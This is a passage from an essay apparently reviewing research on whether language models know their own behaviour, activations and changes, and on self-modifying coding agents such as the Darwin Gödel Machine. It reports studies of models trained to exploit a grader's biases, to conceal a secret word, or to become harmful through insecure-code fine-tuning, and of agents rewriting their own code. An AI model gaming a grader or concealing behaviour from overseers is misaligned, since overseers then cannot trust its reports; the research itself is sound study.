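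In *Me, Myself, and π*, Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) tested whether models have the same advantage without being trained for it. In one task, a model had to predict the word at a given position within the first ten words of its own reply. Across four tasks, models generally predicted themselves better than other models predicted them (p = 0.021). However, the other models were easier to beat because they had not been trained on the behaviour of the model they were predicting.

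Naphade and colleagues also report a result that is hard to explain as the model simulating itself in one go. They gave GPT-5.2 ethical dilemmas and asked it to predict, without reasoning, what it would choose after reasoning at length. These predictions came closer to its eventual choices than its immediate answers did. But the measure they used heavily penalizes confident mistakes, so the predictions may have scored better merely because the question made the model less confident.

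Siyuan Song and colleagues published the best-known negative result in 2025. It concerned temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks each word. Earlier researchers had reported that a model could write a sentence and then correctly estimate its own temperature. According to *In-Context Neurofeedback*, Song and colleagues found that the estimates followed the style of the text. When they told the model to write a "crazy" sentence, it generally reported a high temperature, whatever the actual setting. A different model given the same instruction and sentence could estimate the temperature just as accurately.

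Temperature is a hard case because it takes effect after the network has computed its list of word probabilities, when separate code picks a word from that list. The network never receives the setting. It could still have an advantage over outsiders, since it could in principle detect that the chosen words were ones it had rated as unlikely, but the experiment gave no sign that it did.

### Predicting one's own habits

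In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested whether 12 models knew how they tend to behave, which is different from knowing how they would answer a single question. The study used nine sets of behavioural tests. One set measured how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user pushes back, separately for each academic subject. Each model predicted its own rates, and the researchers calculated the correlation between predictions and behaviour, where 1 is perfect and 0 means no relation.

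When the models had only a description of the situation, the average correlation between their predictions about themselves and their behaviour was 0.04. It rose to 0.24 when they saw the exact test questions. But when Blandfort and Pawar asked the same models about "capable AI agents in general", the answers predicted the models' behaviour about as well, with a correlation of 0.28. Averaging the other models' predictions about themselves gave 0.35. A model's predictions about itself also fitted other models' behaviour almost as well as its own (0.25 against 0.27).

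Similarity between the models does not fully explain this result. The models did behave nearly alike on one set of tests, which measured how well they did in different subjects, so there was little individual behavior to predict. But on some of the tests in which models carried out tasks as agents, most of the measurable variation was specific to each model, and their self-predictions still missed most of it.

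Outside evidence helped models predict their own behaviour, but it didn't help them more than it helped others. Blandfort and Pawar gave each model and a separate analyst, Claude Sonnet 4, the same record of the model's past behaviour. The analyst predicted the model's behaviour better than the model did (0.28 against 0.19). When the question said "you", models consistently gave lower rates for harmful behaviour, on average 15 percentage points below the rates they gave for AI agents in general.

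Blandfort and Pawar suggest a way to reconcile their result with that of Binder and colleagues. When a model answers a single prompt, the network computes the relevant facts in the process, so training can teach the model to report them. A tendency across hundreds of situations exists only in how the weights respond to all of them, not in any one computation, so a model would have to run itself many times and count its errors to learn its own error rate. A system deciding which part of itself to improve would need this kind of knowledge.

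### Explaining one's own decisions

A usable explanation should help someone predict what a model will do next. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measured this in 18 models with 7,000 pairs of similar cases. For example, a model decides whether a patient has heart disease and explains why. A second model, the predictor, then guesses what the first will decide about another patient who differs in at most two respects, such as age and blood pressure. It guesses once without the explanation and once with it. If $A_0$ and $A_1$ are its accuracy without and with the explanation, the score is

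$$\frac{A_1 - A_0}{1 - A_0},$$

the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered. An explanation that raised accuracy from 80% to 86% would score 30%. The models' explanations of their own decisions scored between 11% and 37%.

To test for privileged access, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one written by a model that had given the same answer but came from a different family. The substitutes were less helpful, even when stronger models wrote them. The GPT-5 models scored 35.9% with their own explanations and 31.7% with other models'. Across all five families, the advantage ranged from 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. Some of it may come from the written reasoning that most of these models produce before answering, which the outside model didn't see. But the Gemma 3 models, which don't produce any, also had an advantage, though it was the smallest.

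By those figures, the substitutes also delivered roughly nine-tenths of the benefit. Most of an explanation's usefulness here comes from general good sense about why someone might reach that decision, and a few points come from the explainer being the model that made the decision.

Depending on the model, between 5% and 15% of the explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it went straight on and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight on and explained that, since the numbers were equal, it would avoid taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve, even though the numbers were still equal.

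*Would this change your answer?* (2026) found no privileged access in a related experiment. The researchers trained two models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to judge claims about how changes to a prompt would affect a model's behaviour. Each model was trained on claims about itself and, separately, on claims about the other. Training helped a great deal, but models judged claims about the other model as well as that model did itself. This is a stricter test than the one by Mayne and colleagues, whose outside models had seen only one answer and had no training on the model they were explaining. With enough examples, an outside model may be able to close a gap of a few points.

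### Describing one's own activations

All these tests concern behaviour, which outsiders can observe. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) instead examines activations, the numbers a network computes while it processes text. Researchers can find patterns in these numbers, called features, that appear for particular kinds of input. For example, a feature that becomes active on "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris" probably represents city names.

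Li and colleagues took features of Llama-3.1-8B that an automated method had already described. They fed each feature into an explainer model as if it were a word and trained the explainer to output the description. They then tested the explainer on new features, using a language model to judge how well its descriptions matched the existing ones. They also tested it on full activations, which mix many features, and scored how well each description predicted where in a text the activation pattern would appear.

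| Explainer | New features | Full activations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (the model itself) | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 77.1 | 46.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, translation trained beforehand | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, translation starting from random numbers | 63.9 | 12.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Copying the description of the most similar training feature | 58.5 | 38.9 |

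The 8-billion-parameter model described itself better than a model almost nine times its size described it. On full activations, the larger model did worse than copying the description of the most similar known feature.

But two close relatives of the small model did about as well as the model itself, so the advantage seems to come from using similar activations for similar things, not from being the same model. The 70B model's activations have a different size, so it needed a learned translation to read the small model's features. A better translation nearly tripled its score on full activations, and an even better one might close more of the gap. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) similarly objects that a model explains its own activations well because it already works in that format, which follows from how networks are built and requires no special ability to look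 inward.

The objection doesn't apply to another of Li and colleagues' experiments, which used only text and involved no translation. They added a line such as "Hint: A" to a multiple-choice question and gave Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B the same training to predict whether removing it would change Qwen's answer. Qwen got the full result right 83.4% of the time, and Llama 58.1%. Self-simulation could explain the difference, since Qwen can compute how it would answer without the hint. Before training, Qwen got only 8.9% right, so whatever access it had was of little use until it learned to report the result. *Would this change your answer?* describes the evidence on hints as mixed, because Binder and colleagues found no privileged access there.

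A model can also predict its own activations without private access to them. In a 2025 experiment by Ji-An and colleagues, a model was given sentences such as "I told my baby I loved her when she cried", each with a label calculated from the model's activations. It then predicted the labels of new sentences better than chance. Singh and colleagues showed that a simple classifier could predict some of these labels about as well using only the initial encodings of the words, before the network had processed them. For other labels, which came from a detector of ethical violations, they trained a new detector on shuffled data so that the labels no longer followed the sentences' meaning. The models' accuracy then fell close to that of always guessing the more common label, so they had apparently been classifying the sentences, which any reader could do.

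### Injected concepts

The way to rule out such shortcuts is to change a model's activations without changing the text it reads. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, did this with Anthropic's Claude models, as follows:

1. Record the model's activations as it is about to respond to "Tell me about dust", and subtract its average activations for other words. The difference represents the concept of dust.
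2. Tell the model that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into its network and will do so on some trials.
3. Add the dust pattern to the activations at one layer of the network, from just before the question until the end of the answer.
4. Ask whether the model detects an injected thought and, if so, what it is about.

The text is the same whether or not there is an injection, so someone who read only the question could not tell. Lindsey counted a trial as a success only if the model reported an injection before mentioning the concept and then named the right one. A model that had already mentioned the concept, such as dust, might have inferred the injection from its own output.

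With the best injection strength and the best layer, about two-thirds of the way through the network, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials. It gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. The model often failed to report weaker injections, and stronger ones made it ramble about the concept or produce garbled text. Lindsey also checked whether injections simply make Claude more likely to answer yes, and found that they didn't on unrelated questions to which the answer was no. But when he asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the set-up, just 2 of 50 trials suggested introspection.

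#### Detecting without identifying

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment with 821 concepts on two large open models. At the best layer, Qwen3-235B reported an injection in 53.9% of its coherent answers and Llama 3.1 405B in 31.7%. Neither model reported an injection in the few dozen trials that had none, but neither named the right concept more than 14% of the time at any layer. When Qwen named a wrong concept, it guessed "apple" about three-quarters of the time.

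A model that could partly identify the injected concept would probably make near misses, such as "sand" for "dust". "Apple" looks more like what a model says when it has no information. Lederman and Mahowald argue that the models detect that something is odd and then guess, and that the guesses are sometimes right because the injection itself makes the model more likely to mention the concept. When they stopped the injection before Qwen began its answer, it still detected about as many injections but mentioned the concept much less often, especially after injections in the later layers. Correct names also tended to appear later in an answer than wrong ones.

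*Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) reports a similar split in models that process images as well as text. Qwen3-VL-8B reported 61% of injected concepts but named only 3.3%, compared with 8.7% when it wasn't asked about its thoughts. Gemma-3-27B, an exception among the models tested this way, named the concept more often when asked about its thoughts.

Even the evidence that models detect injections is fragile. Lederman and Mahowald found that at many layers, an injection made a model about as likely to report an injection in another model as in itself. At one of Qwen's better layers, it also made the model report the feeling of having hands in 29% of trials. Qwen still detected its own injections more often at that layer, so these controls account for a good deal of the effect but not all of it. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) covers eight open models and twelve benchmarks, and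 reports effects far too small to be of practical use, even where they are statistically distinguishable from zero.

#### A failed replication

An independent researcher also tried the experiment on Llama 3.1 405B and got no successes in 400 trials. He suspected that the ability comes from the way Anthropic trains Claude. Lederman and Mahowald's results suggest a simpler reason, which is that he injected the concepts at the wrong layers. He used layer 84 of 126 in the 400 trials, because a layer about two-thirds of the way through had worked best in Claude, and layers between 70 and 100 in further attempts. In Lederman and Mahowald's tests, Llama did best at layer 30. At layer 80 it named the right concept in only 0.7% of coherent answers, which would give about three successes in 400 trials even if every answer were coherent. The failed attempt also used only two concepts and a compressed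 version of the weights. It shows that the best settings for Claude don't carry over to Llama, but not that Llama lacks the ability.

#### Internal states or general oddness?

Singh and colleagues doubt that these models detect anything about their internal states as such. They added trials that left the activations unchanged but included instructions like "You are obsessed with X" in the prompt. When Llama-3.1-70B could choose only between "injection" and "nothing", it often labelled these trials as injections too. When it had a third option for manipulated text, it did little better than chance. Gemma-3-27B also failed to tell the two kinds of interference apart.

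So a model may have a general alarm for anything unusual, whether the cause is in the text or in the network. Singh and colleagues conclude that this isn't introspection in the strong sense, which requires one process to monitor another. That standard is demanding, and a system could have useful self-knowledge without meeting it. People who feel dizzy often can't tell whether the cause is an illness or the heat, but they have still noticed something about themselves. However, an alarm that responds the same way to a strange prompt and a damaged network gives a system little help in repairing itself. Singh and colleagues couldn't test Claude, since outside researchers have no access to its activations.

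### Does self-knowledge grow with the model?

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, warn that as models get larger, the gap between what they can do and what people understand about them may widen. Yampolskiy predicts that a system's understanding of itself would fall behind in the same way. There is little evidence on this, and the studies comparing models of different sizes have conflicting results.

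Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026) report the clearest rise with model size in *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*. They first showed that asking small models whether they detect an injection doesn't reveal whether they do. In Llama-3.1-8B, an injection made "yes" more likely by the same amount whether the question was about injected thoughts or about whether humans can breathe underwater. So they injected a concept into one of five sentences and asked the model which one. At the best layer and strength, a Llama model with 1 billion weights did no better than chance (20%), one with 3 billion got about 65% right, and one with 8 billion got about 88% right.

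Those are best cases. In a version with ten sentences, averaged over a range of layers and strengths, the three models scored 9.6%, 14.4% and 16.8%, from smallest to largest, where chance is 10%. A little training on the task made more difference than model size. After Hahami and colleagues trained all three models, the order reversed. The smallest reached 60.6%, while the largest, which has eight times as many weights, reached only 28.3%.

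The two most capable Claude models that Lindsey tested were the best at detecting injections, but the others' performance didn't closely follow their capability. The last stages of training mattered a lot. Models that had completed only the first stage, learning to predict text, gave so many false alarms that they showed no ability to detect injections. In Lederman and Mahowald's tests, Qwen3-235B detected more injections than the larger Llama 3.1 405B, though models from different companies differ in many ways besides size.

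Explanations improve with model size at first. Mayne and colleagues found a steady rise across six Qwen 3 models and an upward trend in Gemma 3, but no clear trend in the proprietary models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Qwen's smallest model gave explanations that misled every predictor 15.1% of the time, compared with 7.4% for its 32-billion-weight model. In Google's Gemini 3 family, the more capable Pro model gave such explanations more often than Flash, at 7.8% compared with 5.8%. Mayne and colleagues suggest that size matters only up to a modest level of ability.

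The results on habits show no clear improvement with model size. Blandfort and Pawar found that frontier models' self-reports were barely more accurate than those of small models. The difference in correlation was 0.02, with an uncertainty range of −0.12 to 0.17, so they can't rule out a modest change in either direction. Where the frontier models did improve, it was at predicting AI systems in general. The scores from Naphade and colleagues show no simple link to size either, and Hermes 4 405B, one of the largest models they tested, came last.

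Most of these comparisons measure how accurately models describe themselves, which is what Yampolskiy's prediction is about. A model could describe itself more accurately and still lose its privileged access (its advantage over outsiders) if the outsiders improved faster. A self-modifying system doesn't need that advantage to describe itself accurately. Blandfort and Pawar point out that a system could do so without introspection if it could look up records of its own behaviour.

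A flat score is also hard to interpret. A frontier model can do far more than a small one, so its behaviour may be harder to predict. An unchanged score would then mean that its ability had kept pace with the difficulty. But every model gets the same short questions, which cover a smaller share of what a large model does. Its understanding of the rest could be getting worse without affecting the score. To separate these possibilities, researchers would have to vary the explaining model's ability and the explained model's complexity independently. Li and colleagues list both among their questions for later research.

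## Does self-knowledge keep up when a model is changed?

Training changes a model's weights, so what the model had learned about itself may no longer be true. A self-modifying system would have this problem after every rewrite, and version 1,000 might accurately describe version 999 instead of itself. To test for this, researchers can change a model, ask it about itself, and check whether its answers fit the new version or the old one.

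### Explaining a version that no longer exists

Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) ran this test in *Introspective Coupling*, mainly on Qwen3-8B. For one task, they took the multiple-choice questions with hints from Li and colleagues' experiment and recorded the model's answers with and without the hint. They turned each pair of answers into an explanation, such as "without the hint, the answer would change to B", and then trained the model to give these explanations.

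The training also changed how the model answered ordinary questions, so some of the explanations it was learning stopped being true. Suppose the original model answered A with the hint and B without it, but the trained model answers B either way. According to the training data, removing the hint would change its answer to B. The correct explanation is now that its answer would stay B, which the training data never included.

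In another task, the model judged Reddit posts in which people ask whether they behaved badly, and had to explain whether an instruction at the start affected its verdict. In a third, it had to explain whether a description of the user, for example as a sex-education teacher, affected whether it refused a request.

On new examples where the correct explanation differed between the original and current models, the current model's explanation matched its own behaviour 79% of the time for hints, 82% for Reddit verdicts and 63% for refusals. Guo and colleagues call this introspective coupling. Across all the hint questions, including those where the two models agreed, the explanations were right about the current model 88% of the time and about the original 78.5%.

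To check whether the new behaviour was simply easier to explain, the researchers trained a fresh copy of the original Qwen on the changed model's behaviour and explanations. The copy explained the changed model correctly only 78.5% of the time, so the changed model did have an advantage in explaining itself. The copy was at some disadvantage, though, because its own behaviour also drifted and its explanations followed that drift. Four other models, the largest with 32 billion weights, also explained their current behaviour better than their original behaviour.

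All of this depended on a training penalty that discouraged the model's ordinary answers from drifting away from the original model's. The penalty slowed the drift but didn't stop it. When Guo and colleagues left it out, the answers drifted much further and the result reversed. The model's explanations then fitted the original model better than the current one.

### Remembering and recomputing

A model could store facts about its own behaviour, as it stores facts about geography, or it could work out its answer afresh each time by simulating itself. Stored facts can go out of date when the model changes, but an explanation it recomputes each time stays current without any new training. Similarly, someone who has pulled a muscle has to try touching her toes to find out whether she still can, because she can't rely on her memory of the last time she did it. Binder and colleagues had already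 found that models trained to predict themselves adjusted their predictions when their behaviour changed.

Guo and colleagues looked for signs of recomputing inside the network. They took pairs of questions with the same hint, where removing the hint would change the model's answer to one question but not to the other. They copied activations from one question to the other, one layer and position at a time, and measured how far each swap moved the model's answer and its explanation. Swaps that moved the answer also tended to move the explanation, with a correlation of 0.89. The correlation was 0.527 without the penalty and 0.20 in the original model.

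We would expect this if the trained model derives its explanation partly from the computation that produces its answer. But the 0.89 correlation is for the answer with the hint, and the explanation has to name the answer without it. For the answer without the hint, the researchers found a correlation when they copied activations in one direction but not in the other, and they don't know why.

To explain the penalty's role, they hypothesize that the training explanations have to stay mostly true of the model as it changes. Recomputing would then be a good way to match them. To test this, they rewrote the explanations at every training step so that a chosen share fitted the current model. Coupling appeared when at least 70% fitted. At 60% or less, the model's explanations became poor for both versions.

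I wouldn't treat 70% as a general threshold. In another experiment, Guo and colleagues trained Qwen on explanations of Llama-3.1-8B's behaviour, which matched Qwen's own only 53% of the time. Qwen's explanations still fitted Qwen best, although their accuracy fell from 88% to 69%. The 70% figure also comes from training with a learning rate (roughly, the size of each change to the weights) five times the usual one, because false explanations did little damage at the usual rate. At very high learning rates, the model drifted far from the original, yet the advantage for current behaviour grew, which counts against the hypothesis. It therefore isn't clear how much a model can change before its self-explanations become unreliable.

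Explanations can stay coupled to behaviour that the explanation training never covered. Alongside that training, Guo and colleagues taught the model answers to nonsense questions, such as which "microphase label" belongs to a "sorvian crystal specimen", without giving it explanations of those answers. The model still explained its answers correctly 90.5% of the time, and 79.8% of the time on nonsense questions it had never seen. A model without the nonsense training explained this behaviour no better than chance. Explanations also continued to match behaviour when the researchers mixed in more realistic material, such as warm, empathetic replies of a kind that makes models more likely to flatter users. A self-modifying system might therefore keep its explanations current by including some explanation training in every round of changes.

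### Habits that nobody described

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on examples of a habit, such as choosing risky bets over safe ones, without ever describing the habit. When asked about themselves, the models could often describe the habit they had learned.

In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025), Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues repeated the experiments on open models, changing only a small part of one layer. A model trained on risky bets described itself correctly every time when asked questions like "Which do you prefer: risk or safety?" A model trained to write insecure code did so in 85% of its answers. Other models learned a game in which they had to get the user to say a secret word without saying it themselves. Their answers revealed the word 66% of the time when it was "ring" and 56% when it was "spring".

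Adding one fixed pattern to the activations, with no change to the weights, produced nearly the same reports. This suggests that the behaviour and the report could change together because they have a common cause. A pattern that means something like "risk" could make a model choose risky bets and also write "risk" when asked what it prefers, without knowing anything about its choices. The patterns were also specific to each habit. The ones for risk made a model describe its code as insecure in only about 20% of answers, so these results show no sign of a general ability to notice new habits.

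The results in *Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues, 2025) are harder to explain this way. The researchers invented preferences for 100 characters. One was Macbeth, who was buying a flat and cared about five things, including its size and ceiling height. Each of the five got a random weight between −100 and +100, so Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones. The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices by each character, without including the weights in the training data.

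In separate conversations, the models then made new choices as each character and reported how heavily they weighed each feature. The correlation between the reported weights and the weights implied by their choices was 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. Before fine-tuning, the correlations were 0.10 and −0.01, so common sense about flats doesn't explain the result. A single pattern for "risk" doesn't explain it either, because it couldn't produce 500 different weights.

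Training on correct reports for half of the characters raised the correlations for the other half to 0.74 and 0.75. It also helped with characters whose preferences nobody had trained into the model, raising GPT-4o's correlation from 0.46 to 0.71. Plunkett and colleagues don't claim that the models introspect, since fine-tuning on the choices might also have taught the models to report the weights. The models were also describing rules they follow when playing characters such as Macbeth, which may be easier than describing how they normally behave.

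A model can also acquire a habit and get worse at naming it. Agarwal (2026), in *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?*, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on recipes without garlic, butter, heavy cream, soy sauce or sugar. After training, the model avoided all five in about 90% of dishes, up from 4%. But when asked which ingredients a traditional chef would use and it would avoid, it named 0.16 of the five on average, down from 0.48 before training, partly because it had become much less likely to mention that chefs use these ingredients at all. Adding 20 examples of correct self-description to the training didn't help.

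Yet when Agarwal asked the model which ingredients it would personally use, its answers correctly predicted whether it would avoid each ingredient 87.8% of the time. Predictions based on how often it avoids each ingredient would be right 77.4% of the time. This fits the idea that the model could work out what it would put in a dish but had no stored list of banned ingredients to recall. However, listing ingredients is very close to writing the recipe.

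Recomputing is less useful for habits that show only across hundreds of situations. Blandfort and Pawar found that fine-tuning a model on records of its own behaviour could improve its predictions of that behaviour but also changed how it behaved. The model's predictions then partly described its earlier behaviour.

### Training a model to report its changes

Models are usually poor at reporting new habits without help. *Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that Qwen3 models with 0.6, 4 and 14 billion weights all reported theirs less than 10% of the time. The researchers then made hundreds of versions of a model, most with a single known habit, such as mentioning tidal pools in any context. They used these versions to train one adapter, a small set of extra weights meant to make any of them state its habit. With an adapter, larger models did much better than smaller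 ones. The smallest Qwen3 model correctly reported 37.7% of habits that the adapter had not seen in training, and the largest reported 77.3%.

The adapters work better for recent changes than for old ones. When Shenoy and colleagues added a habit to a model after training the adapter, the model reported it 22% to 26% of the time, compared with 8% to 10% when the model already had the habit before the adapter's training began. They tested only two habits this way, but the difference matters for an AI that modifies itself many times, because by version 1,000 most of its habits would be old.

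They also tested a model trained to exploit an automated grader's biases through 52 related habits. Its answers disclosed 16 of the habits with the adapter and two without it. They never included the aim that connected the habits, which is probably what a usable explanation would most need.

Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, tried the same method on seven other hidden behaviours. It missed some of them entirely and consistently reported wrong behaviours instead. Their own adapters, each made for one fine-tuned model from that model and its training data, detected all seven. A self-modifying system could use this method if it kept its training data, but it would need a new adapter after each change.

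A model's report about itself may be accurate without depending on the thing it describes, in which case it can become wrong when that thing changes. Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, trained small models to report the activation of a single neuron. The reports were very accurate on ordinary text. But when the researchers overwrote the neuron's value, the reports often didn't reflect the new value, especially for neurons in later layers. The models had apparently learned to predict the value from other signals that normally accompany it.

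Training on overwritten values mostly fixed this. What the models learned carried over to new positions in a text but not to neurons or layers missing from the training. A system that added layers to itself would have to learn separately to report on them.

### Networks that become easier to predict

A system could also keep up by becoming simpler. Premakumar, Vaiana and colleagues (2024), in *Unexpected Benefits of Self-Modeling in Neural Systems*, gave small networks an ordinary task, such as recognising handwritten digits, and also had them predict some of their own activations. Training minimised

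$$\mathcal{L} = w_c L_c + w_s L_s,$$

where $L_c$ measures errors on the ordinary task, $L_s$ measures errors in self-prediction, and $w_c$ and $w_s$ set how much each one counts. A network can reduce $L_s$ by predicting better, but it can also change its activations so that they are easier to predict.

The networks did become simpler. Premakumar and colleagues measured how widely the weights in the last layer were spread and roughly estimated how many parameters each network was effectively using. Both measures fell in networks that recognised digits, classified photographs or judged whether film reviews were positive. In most cases they fell further when self-prediction counted for more. But the two smallest digit networks failed to learn the digits properly when self-prediction counted for too much.

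Yampolskiy mostly assumed that a system's complexity grows as it improves, but this experiment shows that a self-model can make a network simpler. However, the networks hardly improved at their tasks, apart from a small gain on film reviews. The self-model was also very basic. In the digit networks, the prediction layer received the same activations it had to predict, so in principle it could have copied them. Nobody has shown that the simpler networks were easier to explain. *Testing Components of the Attention Schema Theory in Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) extends the idea to agents that work together, and suggests that learning to predict their own attention may help them predict the attention of others.

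In *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?*, Tomaszewski (2026) had a small artificial system disturb its own parts, one at a time and in pairs, and learn from the effects. The system then predicted the effects of disturbing pairs it hadn't tried, and its average error fell from 0.0335 after trying four pairs to 0.0148 after 56. It learned which parts could substitute for each other, but it couldn't reliably tell which parts mattered only in combination. Using this self-model to choose changes to its structure worked better than choosing at random, but not significantly better than a simpler method that used the recorded results directly.

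A system could repeat such experiments after every modification, but the work required would increase as the system grew. Ten parts form 45 pairs, while 1,000 parts form 499,500 pairs and far more groups of three. Tomaszewski's system didn't have to try every pair, and a modular system might need to try only a small fraction of them.

### More than one change

In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) fine-tuned three sizes of GPT-4.1 twice. They first used wrong answers to trivia questions or insecure code. Training on either can make a model harmful in unrelated conversations too. They then used correct answers or secure code. At each stage, the models rated themselves on traits such as "harmless or harmful", and a separate model scored their replies to provocative questions.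 The table gives averages over the three sizes, from 0 (harmless) to 1 (harmful).

| Training data | Harm after first change | Self-rating after first change | Harm after second change | Self-rating after second change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| Code | 0.39 | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.23 |

The self-ratings moved in the right direction both times, but after the second round of trivia training they fell by more than three-quarters while measured harm fell by only about two-fifths. The mismatch came from the two smaller models, which again described themselves as fairly harmless while still giving harmful replies. The two scales aren't strictly comparable, because the harm score used the worst of ten replies to each question. Still, a system that relied on its self-rating would have overestimated how well the repair worked.

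Vaugrante and colleagues tested two changes, but a self-modifying system might make thousands. Suppose a system kept training on its original explanations, and each round of modification falsified 2% of those that were still true. After 18 rounds, fewer than 70% would be true. The system could avoid this by making new explanations, since each one in the hint experiment requires only running the model twice, with and without the hint.

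But someone has to think of removing the hint. In nearly all of these experiments, researchers chose the change and then asked about that kind of behaviour. Someone who has just trained a model on risky bets knows to ask it about risk. A system that rewrote itself for some other reason, and became more reckless as a side effect, might never check for recklessness.

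## What happens in systems that rewrite their own code

In nearly all of those experiments, a researcher chose the change. Other researchers have built systems that choose and write changes to their own code. Logs from these systems show how well the changes work and whether a system has to understand itself to make them.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine needs a proof before it rewrites itself. The system in *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) runs tests instead. It starts with a single coding agent, made up of the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet and some Python code around it. At first this code gives the model only two tools, one that runs commands and one that can view a file or overwrite it completely.

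The system then repeats these steps:

1. It picks a parent from an archive of agents, favouring those with high scores and few working offspring.
2. Another language model, o1, usually reads the log of a programming task that the parent failed, including the results of tests the parent never saw. It proposes one general improvement.
3. The parent writes the change into its own code, which produces a new agent.
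4. The new agent attempts 10 programming tasks. Agents that do well enough attempt about 50 more, and the strongest attempt 200 in all.
5. The new agent joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scored worse than its parent.

The first agent solved 20% of the tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real programming problems from GitHub. After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50%. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. One useful change let the agent replace a chosen piece of text without rewriting the whole file. Another had it make several attempts at a task and use a language model to pick the best.

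Some of these improvements also helped other models. When Zhang, Hu and colleagues ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet with the code that had evolved on SWE-bench, its score on that benchmark rose from 19% to 59.5%. But the code that had evolved on Polyglot raised the scores of two Claude models on that benchmark by little more than one percentage point.

Many of the changes did serious damage. Only 51.3% of the new agents could still edit code, which an agent must do to modify itself again. If every change carried that risk, a system that kept no older versions would still be able to edit code after ten changes in a row in only about one of 800 attempts. The Darwin Gödel Machine avoids this by discarding broken agents and returning to its archive. Without the archive, it could build only on its latest working version and reached just 23%.

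The machine rewrites only code in its scaffold, the part of an agent that is easiest to inspect. It never changes its language model's weights, its rules for choosing parents or the tests.

### Did the agents know what was wrong?

An agent that understood why it had failed a task should be able to fix that specific failure. *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (Rong He, 2026) tests this using the machine's public logs. The machine picks the task at random from those the parent agent failed, so the parent's other failures provide a fair comparison.

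In 145 modifications, the new agent solved the chosen task 12 times (8.3%), compared with an expected 16.4 if the choice of task had made no difference. The new agents solved 11.6% of the other tasks their parents had failed. Chance could easily explain this gap, but an advantage of 10 percentage points for the chosen tasks would almost certainly have shown up.

The diagnoses may still have been right. The prompt asked for general improvements, and a change that removed the cause of every failure would help the other tasks as much as the chosen one. For example, three different failures led to the same sensible proposal to let the agent edit a range of lines.

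However, the changes did little good on average. On SWE-bench, a typical change fixed about seven tasks out of 58 and broke about six. Rong He simulated the run with the machine's own rules for selecting agents, but used a mix of helpful and harmful changes whose average effect was zero. The best score in a typical simulation was 51%, compared with 50% for the real machine. This shows that selection could have produced the result without any understanding of the failures, though it doesn't show that the real changes were undirected, because the simulation took its settings from the same run.

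Agents with higher scores also didn't make more helpful changes to themselves. They may have become better at making changes that work at all, since only 32.5% of new agents could edit code when the original agent made every change. But the logs contain little evidence of recursive improvement in Yampolskiy's sense.

Feedback can direct a change in simpler cases. In a separate experiment, a small model, Qwen3-4B, revised its own instructions after seeing one of its failures. It repaired that failure 20 percentage points more often than when it saw a different failure of the same kind. But the repair didn't reliably improve its answers to new questions. Those improved mostly when many failures had a single cause that the model could edit.

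### Judging agents by their descendants

An agent's own score is a poor guide to how good its descendants will be. The Huxley Gödel Machine, which Wenyi Wang and colleagues introduced in 2025, therefore chooses parents by the pooled success rate of an agent and all its descendants. If $S$ and $F$ are the group's total successes and failures, the rate is

$$\frac{S}{S+F}.$$

Suppose agent A solves 30 of 60 tasks and its descendants solve 100 of 400, while agent B solves 24 of 60 and its descendants solve 200 of 400. A's pooled success rate is 28% and B's is 49%, so the machine would usually build on B. According to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), Wang and colleagues proved that a system with access to the true value of this measure could simulate a Gödel machine, under certain assumptions. A real system can only estimate that value from a limited number of tests, and it can learn that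 B's descendants do well without learning why.

Later systems can change more of the modification process. The Darwin Gödel Machine used a fixed method to write instructions for its next modification, but *Hyperagents* (2026) describes agents that can rewrite that method. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) also lets the AI reviewers evolve. For a set period, one reviewer grades the coding agents' work while rival reviewers compete on examples with known correct verdicts. If a rival does better, it replaces the reviewer, and the system deletes the scores that depended on the old one.

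On DeepSWE, a benchmark of long programming tasks, the best Red Queen agent solved 82.1% of the tasks held back for the final test, while the best agent from a search based on the Huxley method solved 75%. The two searches did about equally well at first, but the Huxley-based one then stopped finding better agents.

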